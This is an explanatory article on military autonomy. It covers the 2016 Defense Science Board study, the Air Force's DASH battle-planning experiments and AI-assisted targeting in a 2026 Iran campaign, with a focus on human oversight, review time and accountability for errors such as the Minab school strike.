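# Military programmes for autonomous swarms, autonomous air operations and cyber-resilient vehicles, and who answers for what they do

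## The 2016 study and the four ideas it proposed

Military autonomy is the use of software to make choices about how to act that a person would otherwise make, within limits that people have set. By the mid-2010s armed forces relied on it for parts of missile defence, for navigating uncrewed vehicles and for protecting computer networks. In its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), the Defense Science Board urged the US Department of Defense to go much further. The Board is a federal committee of scientists, executives and retired officers that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice. Its recommendations are not binding and do not represent the department's official position. It had advised on military science and technology since the late 1950s, as Micah Zenko noted on the day of the study's release in *The Pentagon Plans for Autonomous Systems*, a comment for the Council on Foreign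 Relations.

The Pentagon's acquisition chief ordered the study in November 2014. Ruth David and Paul Nielsen, a retired Air Force major general, led a group with members from Amazon, Google, IBM, Boeing and the national laboratories. The group finished gathering information in August 2015 and made 26 recommendations. Eleven concern how the Pentagon designs, tests, buys and governs autonomous systems. Ten describe demonstration projects that could start at once, and five describe longer-range "stretch problems". The Defense Science Board thought the first eleven far more important, and more urgent, than any single programme.

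### Stretch problems

A stretch problem is a goal that the Defense Science Board called "hard-but-not-too-hard", which teams pursue through repeated prize competitions. The best ones rely mostly on existing technology and require new technology only to combine the pieces into a working system. The Board's models included the Grand Challenges of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which offered cash for vehicles that could drive themselves off-road and later in traffic, and the Ansari X PRIZE, which paid $10 million for a privately financed crewed spacecraft. Organisers expect early failures. They define success and let competitors choose the method.

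Four of the five stretch problems concern military operations directly. In the Army's "swarm games", one side would send hundreds or thousands of simple, cheap machines against a target such as a fuel depot while the other side tried to stop them. DARPA would run two contests. In one, software would look for signs of large-scale break-ins on the Internet of Things, the mass of networked devices that sense or act on the physical world. In the other, military vehicles would have to detect a cyberattack, keep working through it and restore their own systems. The Air Force Research Laboratory would fund rival teams to produce, within one hour of target development, a new air attack plan and air tasking order (the daily order specifying what each air unit flies, when and against what).

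| Idea | Sponsor | Estimated cost | Form of the contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm games | Army acquisition office | About $25 million a year | Annual games, attackers against defenders |
| Intrusion detection on the Internet of Things | DARPA | $80 million over five years | Repeated contests, intruders against detectors |
| Cyber-resilient vehicles | DARPA | $60 million over six years | Annual contests, attackers against defenders |
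| Air attack plan within one hour | Air Force Research Laboratory | $25 million a year | At least two teams, with a test every 18 to 24 months |

The study proposed a fifth stretch problem, in which DARPA would have spent about $75 million over four years forecasting how social movements abroad might unfold and how American actions might affect them.

Running all four proposals at once would have cost about $76 million a year, compared with the nearly $3 billion that the United States was spending on uncrewed aircraft in 2016. In the two DARPA contests, the Defense Science Board wanted prizes for defence to be ten times larger than prizes for attack, because it considered attacking inherently easier.

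The Board also wanted operators, testers, buyers and policy officials to take part from the beginning. It warned that under the department's usual sequence, the department might discover a conflict with policy only after buying a system. The contests were therefore partly a way to find out what rules such systems would need, and the Board expected policy officials to learn from them about matters such as rules of engagement.

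### Autonomy as delegation

The Defense Science Board defined autonomy as the result of "delegation of a decision to an authorized entity to take action within specific boundaries", where the entity is a software algorithm. A system that follows rules that permit no deviation is automated, not autonomous. An autonomous system must be able to devise different courses of action and choose among them to reach a goal, using its information about the world, itself and the situation. The Board added that no machine or person is strictly autonomous. It counted planning and advisory software ("autonomy at rest") as well as robots and vehicles ("autonomy in motion"), so the study includes both an air planning tool and a drone swarm.

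The definition focuses on the people who hand a decision over. Four years earlier, the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) had rejected the then common practice of grading machines by "levels of autonomy". Its task force argued that such scales focus on the computer rather than its collaboration with an operator, and wrongly imply that a vehicle works at one level for a whole mission. The task force asked designers to state which functions and responsibilities belong to the human and which to the computer, and to expect the split to change with the phase of the mission and the level of command. On this view, "how autonomous is it?" is a poor question to ask about a drone, because the drone may choose its own route, need permission to fire, and return to base unprompted when it loses its radio link.

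Swarms fit the 2016 definition of autonomy awkwardly. Each machine would follow a few simple, pre-defined rules, which sounds like automation, and the Defense Science Board called such swarms autonomous "by assumption". The best defence of the label is that the group's behaviour can vary even though each machine's rules are simple. Ants that follow a few simple rules can link their bodies into a floating raft, and a swarm of machines might adapt in a comparable way. Emergent behaviour of this kind arises from the members' simple rules but is hard to predict from them. The Board conceded that it would be difficult to know in advance whether a swarm's adaptations would help or harm a mission, so a commander who launches a swarm delegates a decision without a reliable forecast of its outcome.

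The Board listed six conditions that favour autonomy, including dangerous missions, long endurance and unreliable communications. Two reasons for autonomy recur in the four ideas: some tasks are too fast for people, and some involve too many things for people to control. A vehicle's subsystems may need to respond to a cyberattack far faster than a person can react. Nobody can steer a thousand drones individually or read the traffic of billions of devices. Air planning involves both problems, since the planner must match many aircraft to many targets before the enemy changes its plan.

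If software has to make decisions because people are too slow or too few to make them, people will not be able to check each one either. They then have to control the software beforehand, by setting limits and testing it, or afterwards, by reviewing the record of its decisions.

### Trust, policy and accountability

The Defense Science Board treated trust as the main obstacle to wider use. It distinguished the trustworthiness engineers build into a system from the trust people place in it, and wanted the two to match. A commander who trusts a system too much or too little will misuse it. Commercial practice offered limited help, because commercial systems such as warehouse robots rarely face an intelligent opponent trying to deceive them.

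Among the barriers to trust, the Board named four missing properties that bear directly on responsibility:

- Observability: people can see the relevant facts about what the machine is doing.
- Predictability: they have enough warning signs to anticipate what it will do next.
- Directability: they can step in, correct it or end its action in time.
- Auditability: the machine preserves an unalterable and comprehensible record of the reasoning behind its decisions.

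Auditability is perhaps the hardest to provide. The Board suggested a second processor that could serve as a "black box" recorder, and logging inputs and outputs is feasible. But the Board also noted that some algorithms, including deep neural networks, may reach decisions very differently from humans, so people might not understand a decision even with a complete log of it. Systems that learn are harder still to audit because their behaviour drifts from what testers examined, and the Board judged the department's testing methods inadequate for them.

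On policy, the Board relied on Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 rules for autonomy in weapons. By the Board's account, the directive did not forbid lethal autonomous weapons but subjected their development to a much more rigorous review and required appropriate human judgment over the use of force. That standard does not require a person to approve each shot. The Board added its own commitments that most autonomous combat systems should act under the direct oversight of a field commander, and that only humans should be able to change the mission's parameters or the rules of engagement.

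Zenko was not quite right to say that the Board made no specific recommendations on fully autonomous lethal systems in offensive operations. One of the ten demonstration projects was a $60 million experiment in laying a "minefield of autonomous lethal" underwater vehicles, which would recognise enemy ships by their acoustic and radio signatures and close in on them. The test would use simulated charges. The swarm chapter describes quadcopters that wait across a contested area, detect an enemy radio transmission, fly into the transmitter and explode.

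The Defense Science Board applied different standards to these proposals. It made communication links optional for a team of drones supporting ground troops, except where lethal force was a factor. It envisaged the exploding quadcopters operating with as little human interaction as possible, such as a single "go" command, and without coordinating with one another.

The study said little about accountability. In a project on automated cyber-response, the Board asked the department to clarify who had authority and accountability for the system's design, but it never worked out who should answer if an autonomous weapon killed the wrong people. Prominent scientists had warned against autonomous weapons, and the Board feared a backlash that might also affect non-lethal systems. It treated public objections largely as a problem of persuasion and recommended a communications plan for every autonomous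 programme, with openness about safety measures and audit trails. Such openness is valuable, but it does not address the objection that a machine should not select human targets at all.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe human control by a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. With a human *in the loop*, the system waits for a person to select or approve the action. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human *out of the loop*, the system, once activated, selects and carries out the action without human intervention.

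An operator can be in the loop or on the loop with the same weapon, depending on its mode. The Defense Science Board described air and missile defences with two modes. In manual mode, the operator is in the loop and validates each target before launching an interceptor. In automatic mode, the operator is on the loop, and the system detects and engages targets by itself unless the operator calls off the engagement.

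The terms are useful shorthand but can mislead, because a person described as "on the loop" may have no practical means of stopping the machine. A supervisor on the loop has control only with enough information to spot an error, enough time to react and a working link. The Board noted the long-documented problem that people busy with another task do badly when they must suddenly take over from automation and diagnose a complex fault. It also noted that designers may let a machine take control from its human supervisor, for instance when it receives contradictory instructions.

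### Four senses of responsibility

If one of the Board's waiting quadcopters misidentified an ambulance's radio as an enemy transmitter and destroyed the ambulance, asking who was responsible would mean asking at least four questions.

Moral blame concerns whether it is fair to hold the death against someone. It usually depends on what that person knew or should have known, and on whether they could have acted otherwise. The officer who gave the "go" command may deserve blame for launching the swarm near a hospital, or may deserve none if the designers had assured everyone that the swarm could tell the two kinds of signal apart.

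Criminal liability is narrower, because a court needs a defined offence, a defendant and proof, normally including proof of a guilty state of mind. An honest and reasonable mistake may not be a crime. Command responsibility extends liability to commanders who knew or should have known of their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them, but the liable party is still a person.

A state owes its duty of reparation to other states, and that duty does not depend on convicting anybody. If the attack was a wrongful act of the state's armed forces, the state is responsible for it and must repair the harm, even if every individual involved has an excuse.

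The duty to give an account means explaining what happened, and why, to those entitled to ask, such as investigators, a legislature or the families of the dead. It applies even if the inquiry clears everyone. It is also the duty that depends most on engineering, because an officer cannot explain a decision if there is no record of how it was made.

One of the four can apply without the others. A government might pay compensation while no one stands trial, or a commander might accept moral blame for an attack that broke no law. Anyone who claims that "nobody is responsible" for what a machine did therefore needs to specify which sense of responsibility they mean.

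### Four questions for any system

The definition of autonomy as delegation suggests four questions to ask about a particular case: who delegated which decision, within what limits, who could stop the system, and what record remained. The limits matter because the delegation holds only within them, and they protect people only if somebody can stop the system when it exceeds them. Without a record, nobody can judge afterwards whether the system stayed within its limits. The last two questions correspond to the directability and auditability that the Defense Science Board wanted from designers.

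Applying the questions to the quadcopters exposes gaps in the design. The engineers who set the signal threshold, the officials who approved the weapon and the commander who chose the area and gave the order all share in the delegation. The limits are a radio band, a signal strength and a patch of ground, none of which distinguishes a soldier from a medic. The Board specified no means of recall, and it expected these swarms to operate under jamming, which would make any recall unreliable. It wanted instruments on the test range that could replay each game, but it described no recorder for the quadcopters themselves, which are cheap and destroy themselves when they succeed.

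In air planning, the software proposes a plan and a commander can refuse it before any aircraft takes off. But the Board also wanted planning to run continuously in the background, with the software comparing the plan with events and helping the commander redirect aircraft already on their missions. The faster those proposals arrive, the less time the commander has to examine each one before approving it.

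## Planning air operations by machine: the DASH experiments

An air campaign runs on a daily cycle, which US joint doctrine divides into six stages. The commander sets objectives and priorities, and target specialists draw up a ranked list of targets. Planners choose weapons and match aircraft to targets to produce the master air attack plan. Staff turn that plan into the air tasking order and send it to the units, whose crews plan and fly their own missions. Analysts then assess the damage, and their findings shape the next round of guidance.

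The 2016 stretch problem concerned the middle of the cycle. According to the Defense Science Board, the master plan took 12 hours to produce, and a large operation needed as many as 40 to 50 people to do it. They worked mostly by hand, with separate computer models for individual aircraft and weapons. They had to finish 24 hours before execution to leave time to write and distribute the order and for crews to prepare, so planning began at least 36 hours ahead. The Board expected a capable enemy to exploit that delay by preparing several plans, starting one as a decoy and switching to another once the Americans could no longer adapt.

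US forces had already worked around the formal order in recent wars. In Afghanistan, they cut the time between identifying a target and destroying it to under 20 minutes. In Iraq, commanders launched aircraft without preplanned targets and assigned them to "kill boxes", geographic areas where crews received their targets later. A later analysis found that almost 80 percent of the targets struck were assigned this way, outside the formal order.

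That finding weakens the case for speeding up the daily order alone. Preparing the master plan in one hour instead of 12 would have done little for crews who were already receiving targets in the air. The Board also wanted software that kept reassigning aircraft during the operation, which would have helped these crews more because they relied on the plan to assign them to kill boxes. But changing assignments during the operation leaves less time for review. Staff may have a day or more to examine a target on the daily list, but only minutes for one that appears after take-off.

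### How software builds a plan

To generate a course of action, a planning program assigns forces to tasks, discards any assignment that breaks a limit on fuel, range, time or risk, and scores the rest. In the simplest version, each strike package (a group of aircraft that attack together) takes one target. Let x_ij equal 1 if package i attacks target j and 0 if it does not. Let v_j be the value of the target, p_ij the chance of success and c_ij the expected cost in fuel and losses. The program looks for the assignment with the highest total of

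x_ij × (v_j × p_ij − c_ij)

over all pairs. Four packages and four targets allow 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 one-to-one assignments. Ten and ten allow 3,628,800.

Sending a package to the target it is most likely to destroy can make the overall plan worse. Suppose that package A has a 90 percent chance of destroying a bridge and an 80 percent chance of destroying a radar, while package B has chances of 70 and 20 percent. A planner who sends A to the bridge and B to the radar can expect to destroy 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 targets. Swapping the two raises the expected number to 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. Now suppose that cloud covers the bridge and B carries infrared-guided weapons, so its chance there falls to 10 percent. The second plan drops to 0.9, which makes the first plan better at 1.1. A program with current weather data will switch to the first plan, but one without it will keep recommending the second with the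 same score as before.

Mathematicians have long known how to solve this simple version without trying every combination. Real air planning is harder because the choices interact. For example, two packages may need the same tanker, or one may have to destroy a radar before another can pass. According to the USC Information Sciences Institute, which worked on a planning project for DARPA, large operations involve more than 1,000 aircraft and take days to plan.

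*SCHARP Scenario Planning Algorithms* (Becker, Fitzpatrick and Smith, 2020) describes the planner that came out of that project. A user enters the air bases, the fuel capacity and burn rate of each aircraft type, the loads it can carry, the number of sorties each unit will provide, the airspace restrictions, and the ranked targets with recommended munitions. The program breaks the job into smaller tasks, and a strike module passes each target to modules that represent individual air units. Each unit module checks whether its unit has aircraft free, finds a route around known threats, works out the timing and munitions, and identifies any need for refuelling or for attacks on air defences. It returns a candidate mission, which the developers call a "bid", or an empty bid if it cannot meet the requirements. Other modules plan the tankers and escorts, and the program assembles the missions into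 an air tasking order.

Dividing the problem up saves time, but good partial plans may not add up to the best overall plan. Becker and colleagues claimed that their software could compute a full order, with hundreds of strike packages and missions, in seconds. It could do so in a fully automated mode, in which the user gives no guidance but edits the plan afterwards.

Replanning also requires a program that compares the plan with events. BAE Systems built one for the same DARPA programme. Its chief scientist explained in AFCEA's *DARPA Offers Advanced Planning System to the Air Force* that the software projects where each aircraft should be and how much fuel and ammunition it should have left, then updates the projection from live data and alerts the duty officer to deviations.

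The SCHARP planner does not need a language model. Its "agents" are ordinary software modules, and an optimiser of this kind keeps to the limits its programmers set. It typically fails because a limit is missing or a number is wrong. A language model generates text from patterns it learned in training. It can read a commander's written intent, which an optimiser cannot, but it may invent a fact or propose a plan that breaks a limit in its instructions. Developers can combine the two by having a language model translate the intent into limits and an optimiser search within them. If the language model mistranslates a limit, the optimiser can produce a plan that is internally consistent but does not match the commander's intent.

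### The three experiments of 2025

The Air Force tested planning software in Las Vegas in a series of two-week events called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. A team working on the Advanced Battle Management System ran them with the Air Force Research Laboratory. That system is meant to connect the service's sensors, command posts and weapons. The participants were mostly battle managers, who direct aircraft and match them to targets during an operation. In each event, companies and a military software team wrote tools for one narrow decision.

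| Event | Date | Decision the software supported | Software teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | April 2025 | Which actions are possible, permissible and desirable against an object | Four companies, one military |
| DASH 2 | July 2025 | Which weapon system best suits an identified target | Six companies, one military |
| DASH 3 | September 2025 | Which complete course of action to propose | Six companies, one military |
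| MASH | May 2026 | All three decisions, linked | Six companies, one military |

DASH 1 had the clearest design. US and Canadian battle managers first worked through a simulated combat scenario with their existing tools, then through similar scenarios with the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, reports that the average decision took one seventh of the time with the software. It also reports that the software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". Because the runs with the software always came second, some of the gain may come from practice.

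The DASH 2 figures are more striking but harder to interpret. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. Recommendations took less than ten seconds, and the machines generated 30 times as many options as the human-only teams. The software was again as accurate as people. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

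Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team, was more reserved. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said that people took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action and the software took roughly eight seconds to produce ten, but that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud. He blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in all the checks, and expected later versions to do better.

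Claude's criticism and the official claim of equal accuracy can both be true, since people make mistakes too. The speeds are harder to reconcile. Claude's numbers imply that the software is 120 times faster per batch of plans and, by Breaking Defense's calculation, 400 times faster per plan. Yet *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the experiments, said it was only 16 times faster. The officials may have been timing different things.

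A larger number of options is not necessarily an advantage either. A person who spent ten seconds on each of 6,000 solutions would need almost 17 hours to read them all, and at 70 percent validity, 1,800 of them would be invalid. The software ranked its recommendations, so a battle manager would look at only the first few. The important figure is therefore how often the top-ranked options are sound, which cannot be determined from a validity rate for the whole output.

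DASH 3 required complete courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose home base had been damaged, investigating an odd electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled Navy vessel. The U.S. Air Force reported that the software accounted for risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and routes, and generated plans in under one minute. Of the best tool's options, 97 percent were "viable and tactically valid". People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options met the same standard.

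### How far the 97 percent goes

The comparison is between the best of several machines and typical human performance, which favours the machines. The official account gives no average for the software and no figure for the best human team. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. The Air Force intends people and software to work together, and Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told the Dayton Daily News that human-machine teams would outperform any person or machine alone. That is plausible, but the published DASH 3 figures do not test it because they compare software with people.

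Ohlund himself gave most of the other caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave the operators problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The experiment used unclassified approximations of real data, which were unfamiliar to people used to the classified originals. Operators and software received the same 20 or so pages of documents, but many operators forgot or misremembered them under pressure. A human success rate of 48 percent in those conditions is a poor estimate of how well experienced staff do their own jobs.

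The software was also new to the material, so the contest was not simply unfair. But the company behind the best tool had cleaned and standardised all the data and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use. The "under one minute" figure excludes this human labour, which companies normally do before putting software into service. A staff whose target list changes every few hours would have to repeat at least part of that work.

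The Air Force also did the scoring. Its laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing, which collected data during the events, is somewhat independent of the team that wants the tools but is still part of the service. The official account of DASH 3 doesn't define "viable" or "tactically valid", or give the number of plans scored. No outside evaluation of the tools from 2025 or 2026 appears to be public, so the best independent evidence is officials' candid answers to reporters' questions.

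DASH 3 was also a weak test of the flaw that Claude had described. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff announced its effects themselves, such as a closed airfield or a delay. Ohlund reported that his team had observed no hallucinations, the fabrications to which language models are prone. Choosing an infrared weapon for a cloudy day is a different kind of error, an omission that an optimiser or a language model could make. Officials told Warrior Maven that the experiments used language models, machine learning and a good deal of ordinary programming. The Air Force did not identify the companies, and its published figures do not show which method produced the 97 percent.

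Generating a course of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how to produce an executable plan. If each step succeeded 97 percent of the time, independently of the others, and nobody corrected the errors, all 13 would succeed only about 67 percent of the time. In practice people will correct some errors, and the calculation suggests how much the Air Force is relying on them to do so. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

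### Linking the tools in 2026

The Air Force began to connect the steps in May 2026 with the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or MASH. One tool recommended ways to deal with a target, a second ranked the capabilities that could carry them out, and a third added the supporting forces. A government-owned program called an orchestrator passed data between tools from different companies. Henley reported in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that members of the Space Force took part alongside Air Force battle managers and that four allied nations observed.

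Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking a week earlier and could now complete five or six in that time. This is the most concrete result of the event, but it is one team's estimate after a week of practice. The operators tested the software's logic and gave their criticism to developers sitting directly behind them. This is a sensible way to improve the software, but it weakens the evaluation because the operators helped shape what they were judging. Ohlund gave no error rate, but told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*) that the analysis was still under way and early trends were similar to those of the earlier events.

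In another DASH, in July 2026, a Space Force member led the crew and the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the scenario. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* quotes officials who said that the framework would let them move proven tools to classified networks, but it gives no scores for speed or accuracy. Ohlund wanted ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These would be a better test than problems with a recognisably valid solution, but much harder to score.

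### What became of the one-hour goal

DASH does not fulfil the 2016 recommendation, because its tools handle single problems during a fight rather than the plan and order for a whole campaign. The Board had proposed milestones of 12 hours, six hours and one hour, with a final trial at Red Flag, the Air Force's large combat exercise. No published result shows a team passing such a trial.

DARPA came closest with Resilient Synchronized Planning and Assessment for the Contested Environment (RSPACE), whose main contract seems to predate the Board's study. The programme paid for both the SCHARP planner and BAE's monitor. Besides speeding up planning, DARPA wanted to spread it across several sites, because one attack or a cut link could disable an air operations centre with up to about 2,000 staff. In March 2019 BAE received $3.1 million for the third phase, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics'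 *DARPA awards BAE Systems contract to further develop autonomous software* (2019).

RSPACE had to pass through Kessel Run, the Air Force's software development unit in Boston, to enter regular service. DARPA submitted the monitor first and hoped that the planner would follow. Its programme manager, Craig Lawrence, told AFCEA that there were "no promises" until Kessel Run had finished its evaluation. No verdict seems to have been published. Lawrence had also learned that planners dislike a tool that produces a finished plan at the press of a button, because they want to direct the process and understand the result.

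The Air Force Research Laboratory, which the Board had named as sponsor, later funded a programme called Fight Tonight. Shephard Media's *BAE Systems harnesses artificial intelligence for air operations planning* reported a $17 million contract for software that generates and reviews operational plans in a game-like environment. Kestrel Institute, where the SCHARP planner's developers worked, is a subcontractor. The contract is worth less than the $25 million the Board had proposed spending each year, although it covers only part of the programme.

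Thunderforge works at a higher level of command. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, chose Scale AI to build a prototype with software from Anduril and language models from Microsoft (DefenseScoop, 2025). The first users were to be the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Its purposes include developing campaigns and allocating resources across a theatre (Defense One, 2025), which happen well before anyone writes a daily order. The Indo-Pacific command later prepared to use the work in its annual Pacific Sentry exercise, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*. Neither command appears to have published a measure of how good the resulting plans were.

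If the SCHARP developers' claim holds, computing time stopped being the obstacle years ago. An order computed in seconds still needs accurate data and a commander's approval, and then it must be sent to the units and the crews must prepare. The Board had warned that a better tool would not shorten the cycle unless staffing and workflow also changed, which is harder than buying software.

The Board's original worry, an enemy who adapts, has received less attention than speed. In November 2026 Eliahu Niewood, a senior Air Force official, said the service planned to use its tools for exploring courses of action on the enemy side of wargames too (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). He admitted that planners do not really know how to represent the fog of war even for their own side. Playing the software against an opponent that tries to mislead it would test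 the Board's idea more directly than another measurement of speed.

### Who decides, and what record remains

In the DASH experiments, the Air Force delegated the search for options and their ranking to software, while people made the choice. The software did not fly aircraft or release weapons. Ranking is still a substantial delegation, because a commander will rarely consider an option ranked 400th. Authority is also divided, since, as Ohlund noted, an air battle manager cannot order a space or cyber operation and can only prepare it for the commander who can. That commander may see a finished package without knowing which assumptions came from a person and which from a program.

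The limits are the ones that programmers and planners wrote down: fuel, range, timing, airspace and the rules of engagement. None of them ruled out using the infrared weapon in the cloud, which is why the software proposed it. Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, suggested keeping each use narrow. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he argued that operators can check a machine's answer when they have a fairly good intuition of what it should look like. MASH and its successors link the narrow tools together, and operators can rely less on that intuition as the chain gets longer.

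The power to reject a plan before it is carried out is, in principle, stronger control than most autonomous weapons offer, but it depends on having time to check the plan and on resisting automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine recommends. If a commander uses all the time saved to issue more orders, none of it is left for checking. A staff that handles six taskings in an hour instead of one, for example, has about ten minutes for each.

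The experiments left records. In July 2026 laboratory software measured how each trial ran and immediately showed the results to operators and developers. A participant in DASH 2 said the tools usually gave reasons for their rankings. Such reasons help a battle manager, but a language model can write a plausible justification that does not reflect how it reached its answer. After a failed strike, investigators would need to know what data and limits the software used, which options it discarded, what changes people made and how long the approving officer spent looking at the plan.

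## AI-assisted target planning in the 2026 Iran war

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a large air campaign against Iran. US forces used AI to help plan their part, Operation Epic Fury. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, confirmed this on 11 March. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in a video message that a "variety of advanced AI tools" sifted data in seconds so that leaders could decide faster than the enemy could react. He did not name any products. TRT World's *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'* also reported his promise that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

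The most important of these tools was the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 as a narrow experiment in searching drone footage for objects of interest. Google, the first main contractor, declined to renew its contract after more than 3,000 employees protested, and Palantir took over in 2024. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven performed in Iran. Most of the detail therefore comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously.

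### From sensor data to a strike

Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). In simplified form, a target passes through five steps:

1. Detection: image-recognition software scans satellite and drone pictures for objects such as missile launchers and marks them for an analyst.
2. Fusion: the system matches reports about the same object from different sources and shows them as one record on a shared map.
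3. Nomination: staff, helped by the software, compare the records with the commander's objectives and list the ones worth attacking in order of priority.
4. Matching: the software weighs the aircraft and weapons available and offers the commander options.
5. Approval: people review the target and a commander orders the strike. Software then helps to assess the damage.

Sky News Arabia relayed a Wall Street Journal report that AI tools used in the Iran war helped to gather intelligence, choose targets, plan missions, match weapons to targets and assess damage, but played no part in approval.

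A mobile launcher has to go through every step, but a building can skip detection because a military database may already list its coordinates and a classification made years earlier. The planning programs of the DASH experiments and their predecessors take a target's value as given. If the database lists a school as a naval headquarters, such a program will rank it as highly as a real headquarters and choose a suitable missile for it.

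Maven also includes a language model, Anthropic's Claude, which lets staff question the system in ordinary English. The Pentagon was replacing Claude after a dispute over the limits Anthropic set on its use. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest, while The Decoder, summarising earlier reports, wrote that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Both accounts could be true if "suggested" means that Claude picked out or ranked sites already in the database, but no official has explained what it did.

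The clearest sworn account of AI in the campaign concerns threat warnings rather than target planning. On 12 May Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told the Senate Armed Services Committee about a tool that his staff had assembled on the first day of the war. It converted top-secret intelligence about Iranian threats into a form that aircrews and drone operators could receive. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports that this took two or three seconds instead of 20 to 30 minutes. Conley said that the tool put humans "on the loop, instead of in the process the whole time". His testimony about threat warnings is not evidence that anyone supervised target selection in the same way.

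### How much time a reviewer had

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The total reached 13,000 after a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, found that the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. At that pace, reviewing targets one at a time around the clock would leave roughly three to five minutes for each.

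| Period | Targets | One reviewer, time per target | Twenty reviewers, time per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| First month (30 days) | 13,000 | 3 minutes 19 seconds | 66 minutes |
| One day after three weeks | 300 to 500 | 2.9 to 4.8 minutes | 58 to 96 minutes |

These figures assume that everyone works around the clock and that each target needs only one review. If half of the twenty are off shift, the time for each review falls from 29 minutes to about 14. If an analyst, an imagery specialist and a lawyer must each examine every target, the staff needs twenty of each to keep the same pace. CENTCOM has not said how many people reviewed targets or how long they took.

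The 86-second figure is also a poor measure for the opening day, because planners had chosen many of those targets before the war began. Twenty people working on 1,000 targets would have almost five hours for each if they spent ten days, or 86 minutes if they spent three. The preparation time therefore matters more than the pace of the strikes, and officials told the Los Angeles Times that the administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault had shortened that preparation. They also said that staff using Maven prepared lists of proposed targets in several minutes, a task that had taken hours in past conflicts.

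No published account names the person who approved any particular target. American doctrine divides targeting work among intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to check whether targets were legitimate, and that mistakes would follow. His judgement is informed, but he gave no measurements to support it.

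### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. According to the Los Angeles Times, they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Other published totals are as high as 175.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Walls and separate entrances had cut it off from the base by about 2017, and a 2018 satellite image shows painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. In 2019 an American intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site in a system that was not connected to the main database used for targeting, which continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The New York Times reported that Iran's navy had not been a high priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's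 intelligence service. This may help explain why nobody corrected the entry.

President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame for the Minab school strike. *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* (Zee News) noted that weapons analysts then identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not possess. By 11 March, news organisations were reporting that a preliminary military inquiry pointed to US forces, and that CENTCOM officers had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information. Sources for a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also thought the probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list.

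The fullest account came in September from officials involved in the Pentagon's main investigation, who described an accumulation of small failures. They said staff had fed the misclassified site into Maven with other potential targets, and it "ultimately emerged" as a recommended target for the first day. They also said some CENTCOM personnel relied too heavily on the software and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Nobody from the teams that work to prevent civilian harm reviewed the site, according to the same account. The Los Angeles Times published the account, which other outlets credit to Bloomberg. Later articles in the Indian press repeat it without independent confirmation.

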